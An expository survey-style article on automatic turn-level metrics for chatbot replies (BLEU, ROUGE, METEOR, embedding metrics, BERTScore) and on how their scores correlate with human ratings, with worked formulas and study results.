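# Automatic metrics for scoring single chatbot replies, and how well they agree with human judgements

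## Scoring one reply, and what it means to agree with people

A turn-level metric scores a single chatbot reply, as a stand-in for the rating a person would give it after reading the conversation so far. Researchers first borrowed these metrics from machine translation and text summarisation. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) trace the interest in metrics made for conversation to 2016, when Liu and colleagues showed that the borrowed ones were misleading for dialogue.

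Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, write the task as a function:

$$f(c, r, g) \rightarrow s$$

Here *c* is the context (the conversation up to the reply), *r* is the reply, *g* is a reference reply, usually written by a person for the same context, and *s* is the score the metric outputs. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in, and the reference reply is "When was this break-in?" A chatbot in the operator's place might ask whether anyone is hurt, and the metric would score that question. Some metrics use all three inputs. A metric that needs only *c* and *r* is called reference-free.

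Researchers evaluate a metric by asking people to rate the same replies and checking how closely its scores correlate with those ratings.

### Replies, conversations and systems

Scoring a reply is a narrower task than scoring a whole conversation, and the two can produce opposite rankings. For *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) asked paid online workers to rate 124 conversations, some between two people and the rest between a person and one of two chatbots, Meena or Mitsuku. Meena's individual replies received a higher average overall rating than the human speakers' replies (4.19 out of 5 against 3.85), but the conversations between two people were rated higher as a whole than those with Meena (4.60 against 4.11). Mehri and Eskenazi's explanation is that a weaker reply sometimes leads to a better conversation later on.

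Averaging the reply scores does not reproduce people's ratings of the whole conversation. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), in *What is wrong with you?*, studied spoken conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Annotators marked each reply as appropriate or not, and also rated each conversation as a whole. The averaged reply marks correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' own conversation ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They correlated at only 0.16 with the users' ratings.

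A developer may also want to score a whole chatbot, normally by averaging the scores of many of its replies. A metric's agreement with people on these averages (system-level correlation) can be very different from its agreement on single replies (turn-level correlation).

Teams want automatic reply scores mostly because building a chatbot means comparing a great many versions of it. Human ratings are expensive, slow and hard to repeat, so teams tend to save them for the final version. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite a price of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist's labels. An automatic metric costs little and can run after every change. *MultiTalk* (2026), a paper on speech models for long conversations, recommends using an LLM rater (a large language model that scores the output) in this way, as a "reproducible substitute for human evaluation during iterative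 model development". However, a team that tunes its chatbot to a metric that agrees poorly with human judgements risks building one that people dislike. Mehri and colleagues wanted metrics to supplement human evaluation, not replace it.

### How people rate replies

There is no standard way to collect the ratings. Most large studies write a new scheme, and teams use different names for the same idea, such as fluency, readability and grammaticality.

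*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced a reference-free metric of the same name. For this paper, three raters gave every reply six scores. Two were yes-or-no judgements of whether the reply was understandable and whether it used the fact the chatbot was given to work from. Three scores, from 1 to 3, covered how natural the reply was, how well it continued the conversation and how interesting it was. The last was for overall quality, from 1 to 5. Each of these aspects is called a quality dimension. The raters were dialogue researchers, who did a trial round, discussed it and then revised the instructions. "Interesting" needed a rather rigid definition, since people differ on whether a topic such as football is interesting.

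Other teams collect ratings differently. For their 124 conversations, Mehri and Eskenazi asked about eight dimensions, including whether a reply was specific, relevant and correct, and workers could answer "no", "somewhat" or "yes". They had five workers answer each question and dropped the answer furthest from the average if it was too far away. For a set of written conversations, Ghazarian and colleagues used a single three-step scale from dislike to like and took the majority vote of three workers. *DARC* (2026) has people score their satisfaction from 0 to 10.

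Scoring dimensions separately is useful because people weigh them differently. The USR paper fitted a statistical model to each rater's scores and found that one rater's overall judgement depended more on naturalness and another's on the use of knowledge. Averaging several raters' scores evens out these differences, but the metric then aims at a blend that may match no actual person's judgement. Any inconsistency that remains in the ratings also limits how high a metric's correlation with them can go.

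The main alternative to rating replies one at a time (pointwise rating) is to show two replies to the same context and ask which is better (pairwise rating). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". People seem to find comparing easier than grading, though the best direct evidence concerns images, not chat. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five annotators judge images both ways, then converted the single ratings into winners and losers so that the two methods could be compared. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of pairs when they chose directly, and on 52.7% when the winner came from their ratings. Pairwise choices can still change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants who repeated their comparisons three days later preferred the same reply only 68% of the time.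 Pairwise choices also don't show how good either reply is, so the preferred one may still be terrible.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of replies to open-ended requests, collects human judgements in both formats.

### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose each reply *i*, out of *n* replies, has a human rating $h_i$ and a metric score $s_i$. Three correlation coefficients are commonly used, and each ranges from −1 to 1.

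Pearson's *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

To calculate the Pearson correlation, we multiply how far each reply's human rating is above or below the human average by how far its metric score is above or below the metric's average. We then add up these products and divide by the spread of both sets of numbers so that the units cancel.

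Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks instead of raw values. If no two values tie, it reduces to a shorter form, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of reply *i*:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's τ looks at every possible pair of replies. A pair is concordant if people and metric put the two replies in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

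$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Take five replies:

| Reply | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metric score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Metric rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The metric's only ordering mistake is ranking D above E. For Spearman, two replies are each off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. For Kendall, nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. For Pearson, the products add up to 1.30 and the denominator is about 1.97, so *r* = 0.66.

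The same metric, on the same replies, gets a correlation of 0.90 (Spearman), 0.80 (Kendall) or 0.66 (Pearson). Kendall is lower than Spearman because a swapped pair counts twice, once as a missing agreement and once as a disagreement. Pearson is lowest because it depends on the size of the error. Reply D's score of 0.9 is more than double any other score, which pulls the points well off a straight line. Changing that score to 0.5 would keep the order the same but raise Pearson to 0.90.

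Real data behave the same way. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) had an LLM rater count the errors in summaries of psychiatric records and compared its counts with an annotator's. The Spearman correlation was 0.768, but the Pearson correlation was only 0.511. *CliniCIRCA* attributes the gap to a single summary, in which the rater reported 100 errors and the annotator confirmed 5. In *MultiTalk*, one LLM rater reached a Spearman correlation of 0.845 and a Kendall correlation of 0.739 on the same general-quality scores. A Spearman figure from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a Kendall figure from another.

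*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out a weakness of rank coefficients: putting two almost equally good replies in the wrong order hardly matters, but it counts in full as an error. Ties are another problem, since people who rate on a five-point scale give many replies the same rating. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, therefore use a variant called τ-b, which keeps *C* − *D* as the numerator but shrinks the denominator to allow for tied pairs. They add that LLM raters make ties more common because they usually give whole-number scores.

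If a metric's scores are all off by the same amount, such as one point too low, none of the three coefficients changes. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), which tests LLM raters on grading German legal exams, reports the average size of the error alongside the correlations. A constant offset matters little to a developer who only wants to know which of two replies is better, but a great deal to one who wants to block every reply below some threshold.

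Where the judgements are categories, such as "good" and "bad" or "A wins" and "B wins", the simplest measure is the share of cases in which two raters agree. That share can flatter them. Suppose each of two raters calls 90% of replies good. Even if they answered at random in those proportions, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out:

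$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 85% of replies, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, has an extreme example of high agreement with a low kappa. Two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on one question, with a kappa of 0.985, and 97.75% of the time on another, with a kappa of −0.010. Nearly all the answers to the second question were the same, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. The annotators may well have been right almost every time, but their agreement is little evidence that they could spot the exceptions.

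Plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure based on disagreements, also handles more than two raters and missing ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues report an alpha of 0.31 for their three-step scale, which they describe as fair agreement.

### Many good replies to one message

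Conversation is harder to score than translation because good replies to the same message can differ in meaning as well as wording. In the emergency call, the reference reply is "When was this break-in?", but "Is anyone hurt?", "Was anything stolen?" and a promise to send someone right away are also good replies, and they share hardly any words with it. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

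Valid translations of a sentence vary much less than valid replies to it. *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020) gives the example "I like cheese". Japanese translations of this sentence overlap heavily in both words and meaning, because the input determines their content. When the same sentence opens a conversation, the other speaker can agree, ask a question or talk about something related. That freedom depends on the message. A request for the capital of France has only one right answer, however the chatbot words it.

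A metric that compares a reply with a single reference will therefore mark down good replies for being different. It may also favour bland ones: Gupta and colleagues warn that such a comparison can reward "I don't know", because it consists of very common words. They tried the obvious remedy, which is to collect more references. Online workers wrote four further replies for each of 6,740 contexts, and the metric then scored a chatbot's reply against whichever reference it resembled most:

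$$\text{score}(r) = \max_{g \in G} d(r, g)$$

Here *G* is the set of references and *d* is any measure of similarity. In a test of this approach, five workers rated 500 replies, five for each of 100 contexts. With five references instead of one, the Spearman correlation with the ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR, a metric based on shared words. It rose for all eleven metrics tested, but none reached 0.30. Five references are still a tiny sample of what a person might reasonably say, and Yeh and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect enough to cover the possibilities.

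The other option is to drop the reference and judge the reply against the conversation itself. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) still cites the one-to-many problem as the reason to do this. But without a reference, a metric needs another standard for a good reply, and the families of metrics differ in where that standard comes from.

| Family of metrics | What the score measures | Needs the context? | Needs a reference reply? | Needs human judgements for training? |
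|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Overlap in wording with the reference | No | Yes | No |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness in meaning to the reference | No | Yes | No |
| Models trained to recognise fitting replies | How well the reply suits the conversation | Yes | Some do | A few do |
| Prompted language models (LLM raters) | A rating that follows written instructions | Yes | Optional | No |
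| Reward models | How much people would be expected to prefer the reply | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

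## Counting words shared with a reference reply

The simplest metrics for scoring a single reply measure how many words it shares with a reference reply. The three best known are BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations. ROUGE followed in 2004 for automatic summaries, and METEOR in 2005 for machine translations.

### How the three scores are calculated

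BLEU starts from n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length *n*, it takes the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_k \min(\#_k(r),\ \#_k(g))}{\sum_k \#_k(r)}$$

Here *k* runs over the different n-grams in the reply *r*, and $\#_k(r)$ and $\#_k(g)$ are the number of times *k* occurs in the reply and in the reference *g*. Taking the minimum, which researchers call clipping, means that repeating an n-gram more often than the reference does adds no matches. If the reference contains "when" once, the reply "when when when when" has one match out of four.

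BLEU then combines these precisions, usually up to *N* = 4, with a geometric mean (the *N*-th root of their product) and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, *BP*:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r| > |g| \\ e^{\,1 - |g|/|r|} & \text{if } |r| \le |g| \end{cases}$$

The lengths |*r*| and |*g*| are in words. In the emergency call, the reference reply was "When was this break-in?" Suppose the chatbot asks "When was the break-in?", which means the same thing. Three of its four words match, so $p_1$ = 3/4. One of its three two-word runs matches ("when was"), so $p_2$ = 1/3. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-2 is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.50. No three-word run matches, so $p_3$ is 0. BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are therefore also 0, because the geometric mean multiplies the precisions together. If the chatbot says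 only "When was", every n-gram matches, but the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU-2 from 1 to 0.37.

BLEU was designed to pool counts over a whole test set, where a precision of zero is rare. Zero precision is very common on single replies, so most software adds a small amount to counts of zero, which is known as smoothing.

ROUGE-L, a widely used version of ROUGE, looks for the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that list has *L* words, then

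$$P = \frac{L}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{|g|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* (precision) is the share of the reply that matches the reference, and *R* (recall) is the share of the reference that the reply covers. For "When was the break-in?", the longest list of shared words in the same order is "when was break-in", so *P*, *R* and ROUGE-L are all 0.75.

METEOR tries to allow for different wordings. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, pair up the words of the two texts in three passes: first identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms. If there are several ways to pair the words, the metric picks the one with the fewest crossings. It then combines precision and recall, with nearly all the weight on recall, and takes off a penalty for scattered matches:

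$$F = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

A chunk is a run of matched words that are next to each other in both texts. "When was the break-in?" has three matches in two chunks ("when was" and "break-in"), which gives *F* = 0.75 and a METEOR score of 0.64.

Even in translation, these metrics were much better at scoring whole systems than single sentences. Banerjee and Lavie compared METEOR with human ratings of seven Chinese-to-English systems and found a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. For single sentences, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on a similar Arabic set.

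### Testing the scores on conversation

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of why conversation is harder still. One speaker asks what John wants to do tonight, and John suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot replies "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This answer is sensible, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. METEOR's synonym matching doesn't help, because "film" could match "movie", but that word is in the context, not the reference. The muddled reply "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active" would get a BLEU-2 score of 0.82.

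To see how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues ran a survey on two datasets, one of casual Twitter conversations and one of technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 contexts from each dataset and collected five replies to each context. One was a random reply from elsewhere in the data, two came from systems that pick an existing human message, one came from a system that writes new text, and one came from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the others (a kappa below 0.2). The median kappa among the remaining 23 was about 0.55.

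They also tested three metrics that use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that tend to appear near it. These metrics score a reply by how close its word vectors are to those of the reference. The table shows the Spearman correlation of each metric with the average human rating.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
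| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Word vectors: greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Word vectors: average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Word vectors: extremes | 0.21 | 0.09 |

BLEU-2, BLEU-3, BLEU-4 and the three word-vector metrics had weak but statistically significant correlations with the volunteers' ratings on Twitter, but no metric did on Ubuntu. When the researchers split the volunteers randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets. This shows that the replies differed in ways people could recognise, although any two individuals may not have agreed so closely, because each average combined the ratings of eleven or twelve people.

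The BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 figures are misleadingly high. Nearly all the BLEU-4 scores were practically zero, with only four above one billionth. Smoothing let shorter matches affect the scores, so the ranking was much like BLEU-2's, but the Pearson correlation on Twitter was only 0.14 for both BLEU-3 and BLEU-4, compared with 0.39 for BLEU-2.

Two further checks on the Twitter data suggest that even the BLEU-2 result depended heavily on superficial features. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", which carry little meaning, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.36 to 0.20. They also compared replies within about six words of the reference's length with replies that differed more. The average BLEU-2 score was 0.074 in the first group and 0.042 in the second, while the human ratings were almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

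The word-vector metrics failed differently. In one conversation, a user says they have never felt sadder, and the proposed reply is that the other speaker is "just so happy for you". The volunteers rated this reply badly, but all the word-vector metrics scored it highly, probably because "happy" is close in meaning to "welcome", which was in the reference. These metrics could also give chatbots very different scores without agreeing with people. On Ubuntu, one of them gave two text-writing systems average scores of 0.58 and 0.13, yet it had no significant correlation with the human ratings there.

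With 100 replies per dataset, the usual 95% margin of error for a correlation is roughly ±0.2, and it is probably wider here because the replies come in groups of five to the same context. BLEU-2's true correlation on Twitter could be below 0.2 or above 0.5, and a modest positive correlation on Ubuntu is also possible. The study therefore can't establish which metric is best. It does show that, on replies chosen to range from terrible to good, every metric agreed with people far less than groups of people agreed with each other.

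A later study, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), found that overlap scores correlated negatively with human ratings at the system level. Online workers chatted with ten chatbots and rated the conversations. The chatbots' ratings were very stable, with a correlation of 0.969 between two separate rounds. Their correlation with overlap scores was −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.32 for METEOR, so the chatbots whose replies looked most like the references tended to be the ones people liked least. Ten chatbots is a small number, and the overlap scores came from a fixed test set while the ratings came from live chats, so the lack of any positive relation matters more than the size of these figures.

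### Several references, rated by people

A metric can use several references instead of one and weight them by quality. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) built *deltaBLEU*, a version of BLEU that does both. They searched 29 million short Twitter exchanges for ones similar to those in their test set and took up to 15 replies for each test context. Five online workers then rated how well each reply suited its new context, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to 1.

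For the test message "aww, i can imagine their disappointment", the original reply, "they were very disappointed!!!", has a weight of 0.6, while a borrowed reply about the weather in Russia has a weight of −0.7. For another message, a borrowed reply has a weight of 0.8 and the original only 0.3, so the original reply isn't always the best one to compare against.

The metric keeps BLEU's structure but changes the precision:

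$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{k \in r_i} \max_{j:\,k \in g_{ij}} \{\, w_{ij} \cdot \min(\#_k(r_i), \#_k(g_{ij})) \,\}}{\sum_i \sum_{k \in r_i} \max_j \{\, w_{ij} \cdot \#_k(r_i) \,\}}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the *j*-th reference for context *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. Each n-gram in the reply gets the weight of the best-rated reference that contains it. An n-gram found only in bad references lowers the score. If all the weights are 1, the result is ordinary BLEU.

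With all the references, deltaBLEU reached a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.32 for ordinary BLEU. Ordinary BLEU did slightly better (0.34) with only the well-rated references, because it weights all references equally. Each data point in these correlations is the difference between two systems over 100 replies, rather than the score of a single reply. Averaging over so many replies raises the correlation a lot, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.36 that Liu and colleagues found for BLEU-2 on single Twitter replies.

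This improvement requires many human ratings. The team needed five ratings for each of up to 15 borrowed replies in 2,114 test contexts, or almost 160,000 ratings, on top of about 100,000 used to choose the original exchanges. Developers can reuse the rated references for every new version of their chatbot, but they would need to start again for a new set of contexts. Liu and colleagues considered this kind of annotation often infeasible.

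### Overlap scores for modern assistants

Language models can now write the references instead, and BLEU did surprisingly well with such references in one recent test. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used about 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers to their request. Five strong language models also answered each request, and their answers served as the references. Users preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, which developers train on human preferences, agreed with users about 76% to 78% of the time.

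The crude rule of picking the longer reply agreed with people 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and BLEU did about nine percentage points better than that rule. Chang and colleagues also left out ties, which makes the task easier. BLEU needs good references. With a single reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the longer-reply rule. BLEU was therefore largely measuring how much a reply resembled a stronger model's answer, which is useful for many requests. For example, when a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both English and Ukrainian, the better reply shared the figure of 6.1 billion and the two language headings with the reference. BLEU agreed poorly with people on maths and reasoning, where the same correct answer can take many forms.

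These metrics agree less with human scores when the task calls for judgement. *EuroExec* (2026) tested frontier models on business decisions, and 32 of its questions had expert-written answers. Across single answers, the Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for a version of ROUGE-L. Neither metric reproduced the human ranking of the models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 had identical average BLEU (3.5) and ROUGE (0.41) scores, although their human scores ranged from 3.30 to 3.78. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), where the task is closer to ordinary chat, BLEU's correlations with two human raters were 0.08 and 0.02, and ROUGE's were 0.04 and 0.15. The two raters correlated with each other at 0.56.

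Using more references doesn't solve this for open-ended questions. *RECOM* (2026) compared models' answers to Reddit questions with every direct reply to the original post, a median of 14 per question. BLEU and ROUGE reliably scored a real answer higher than an answer taken from a different question, but they barely distinguished between models, and the ranking changed with the version of the metric. A developer could use them to detect completely off-topic replies, but not to choose between two competent chatbots.

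### Tasks with few right wordings

Liu and colleagues suspected that BLEU would do better in narrower tasks, where the content of the reply is fixed and only the phrasing is open. Recent evidence mostly supports them. The questions in *CUS-QA* (2025) are about local knowledge, and the answers are full of names of people and places that a correct reply can hardly avoid repeating. BLEU and ROUGE-L had system-level correlations above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness. In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal exams, the Pearson correlations with blind human grades were 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR. These figures are much more impressive than those from CUS-QA because they are correlations over single solutions, but there were only 45 solutions, and language models wrote just 15 of them.

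Air traffic control is narrower still, since controllers use standard phrases in a standard order, but the choice of metric still matters. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), ROUGE-L correlated at about 0.5 with an LLM rater's overall scores on 4,500 replies, while BLEU-1, which ignores word order, correlated at about 0.1 at most. For computer code, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes a study of harmful code generation in which BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 did not reflect whether the code was correct. Two simpler measures agreed best with human judgements: whether the output was identical to the reference, and how many edits were needed to make it identical.

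## Comparing meanings with embeddings

Metrics based on shared words give low scores to a reply that makes the same point in different words. Embedding metrics compare meanings instead. The word vectors described earlier are one kind of embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts, such as "film" and "movie", have similar vectors. A model can also produce a vector for a longer text.

The usual way to compare two vectors *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

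$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_d u_d v_d}{\sqrt{\sum_d u_d^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_d v_d^2}}$$

Here $u_d$ is the *d*-th number in *u*. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

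### From word vectors to a score

A reply usually has several words, so the metric has to combine their vectors. Liu and colleagues tested three word-vector metrics that each do this differently. At best, these metrics agreed only weakly with human ratings.

The simplest of these metrics is the embedding average. It takes the mean of the word vectors in the reply, does the same for the reference, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two means. This ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get a perfect similarity of 1.

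Vector extrema also builds one vector per text, but in each position it keeps only the word value furthest from zero. If the words of a reply have the values 0.2, −0.9 and 0.5 in some position, the reply's vector gets −0.9. This is meant to give more weight to informative words. Common words appear in many different contexts, which pulls their vectors towards zero, so their values are rarely the ones kept.

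Greedy matching doesn't build a vector for the whole text. It pairs each word of the reply *r* with the most similar word of the reference *g*, averages these similarities, and then repeats the process in the other direction:

$$G(r, g) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r} \max_{v \in g} \cos(e_w, e_v), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{G(r, g) + G(g, r)}{2}$$

Here $e_w$ is the vector of word *w*.

### BERTScore

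One weakness of these older metrics is that they give a word the same vector everywhere, so "bank" is treated as meaning the same in "river bank" as in "bank account". BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, instead produces contextual embeddings, which depend on the rest of the sentence. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) combines these embeddings with greedy matching.

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs each text through the model to get a vector for every token. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every token of the reply and every token of the reference. Precision averages the best match for each reply token, recall averages the best match for each reference token, and F1 combines the two:

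$$P = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j \in r} \max_{i \in g} \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} \max_{j \in r} \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Comparing embeddings handles paraphrases much better than counting words does. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. Zhang and colleagues also compared the metrics with human ratings of single sentences translated into English from seven languages. BERTScore's Kendall correlations with these ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 and were higher than BLEU's for every language.

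Users can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. A token found in one out of five references gets a weight of 1.6, and a token found in one out of a hundred gets 4.6. This weighting made little difference for translations but helped with image captions.

### What happens when "not" is missing

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen and naproxen together. The reference reply is "You should not take both", and the chatbot says "You should take both". In this table, each row is a token of the reference, each column is a token of the reply, and the similarities are made up for illustration.

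| | You | should | take | both | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You** | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| **should** | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| **not** | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| **take** | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| **both** | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Recall is the average of the last column: (0.97 + 0.93 + 0.70 + 0.92 + 0.96)/5 = 0.896. Precision is the average of the highest value in each of the four reply columns: (0.97 + 0.93 + 0.92 + 0.96)/4 = 0.945. F1 is therefore 0.92, even though the chatbot gave the opposite advice.

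The score stays high because every word in the reply has a close match in the reference. The missing "not" affects precision only through small changes in the other words' vectors, and it is only one of five tokens in recall. In a reference of fifty tokens, it would count for a fiftieth. Weighting tokens by rarity would probably make the problem worse, because "not" is common and would count for less. A correct reply such as "No, pick one of them" would probably score lower than the dangerous one because it shares so few words with the reference.

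Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, found the same problem in real outputs. They asked language models to write the conclusions of 81 published medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The models worked from the abstracts of those studies, and the metric compared their conclusions with the published ones. In one version of the test, the researchers first used a language model to reverse the findings in the abstracts. All the models followed the reversed findings and wrote false conclusions.

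BERTScore hardly differed between the real abstracts and the reversed ones. Gemini Flash 2.5 averaged 0.855 with the real abstracts and 0.845 with the reversed ones, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. In five of the seven model set-ups, the reversed conclusions scored slightly higher. A panel of three LLM raters, by contrast, lowered Gemini's average from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5. Medically trained annotators didn't score the reversed conclusions, but on a sample of the others their scores correlated with the panel's at 0.65 to 0.81.

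Swapped names cause similar problems. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for BERTScore was 69%, compared with 76% on ordinary pairs of questions. ROUGE-L did worse, falling from 74% to 54%. Wrong numbers are likely to be a problem too, because "10 mg" and "100 mg" appear in similar contexts.

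### Why raw scores are so high

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values usually fall within a small part of that range. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because of how contextual models arrange their vectors. If most vectors point in similar directions, even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Choosing the best match for each token pushes the score up further.

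To make the numbers easier to read, they paired a million random sentences for each language and model and calculated the average score, *b*. They then rescaled the scores so that this average became 0:

$$\hat F_1 = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

In an example on the software's PyPI page, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the F1 is 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after. This implies that *b*, the typical score for two unrelated English sentences, is about 0.83 with that model. A raw score of 0.92 would become about 0.53. Neither raw nor rescaled scores are percentages, and a rescaled score can be negative if two texts are less alike than the average random pair. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of replies or the metric's correlation with human ratings.

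The range is just as narrow in recent studies. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark in which models continue stories, compared 32 configurations. On a ten-point scale, their average BERTScores ranged from 8.02 to 9.08, while their average scores from LLM raters ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The two rankings of the configurations were still fairly similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70.

*JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested how well metrics measure whether simplified legal sentences keep their original meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human judgements, but it scored above the human rating in 82% of cases. A developer who set a threshold on the human scale would therefore accept too many bad simplifications.

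### One vector for the whole reply

A sentence-embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, often by averaging the contextual vectors of all its tokens. The embedding average does the same with fixed word vectors, but a sentence-embedding model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The metric is the cosine similarity between the reply's vector and the reference's. This doesn't require each word to have a counterpart, which may help when two replies make the same point in very different ways, but it also doesn't show which words lowered the score.

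The choice of embedding model greatly affects agreement with human judgements. *SEFORA* (2026) compared similarity metrics with annotators' scores for pairs of comments on student essays. Pearson correlations were below 0.1 for BLEU and below 0.3 for BERTScore and two small sentence-embedding models. OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large model reached 0.67, but its results depended heavily on the text around each comment and were best with a short prefix saying that the comment was an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph. *SEFORA* concluded that the agreement was still too low for reliable evaluation.

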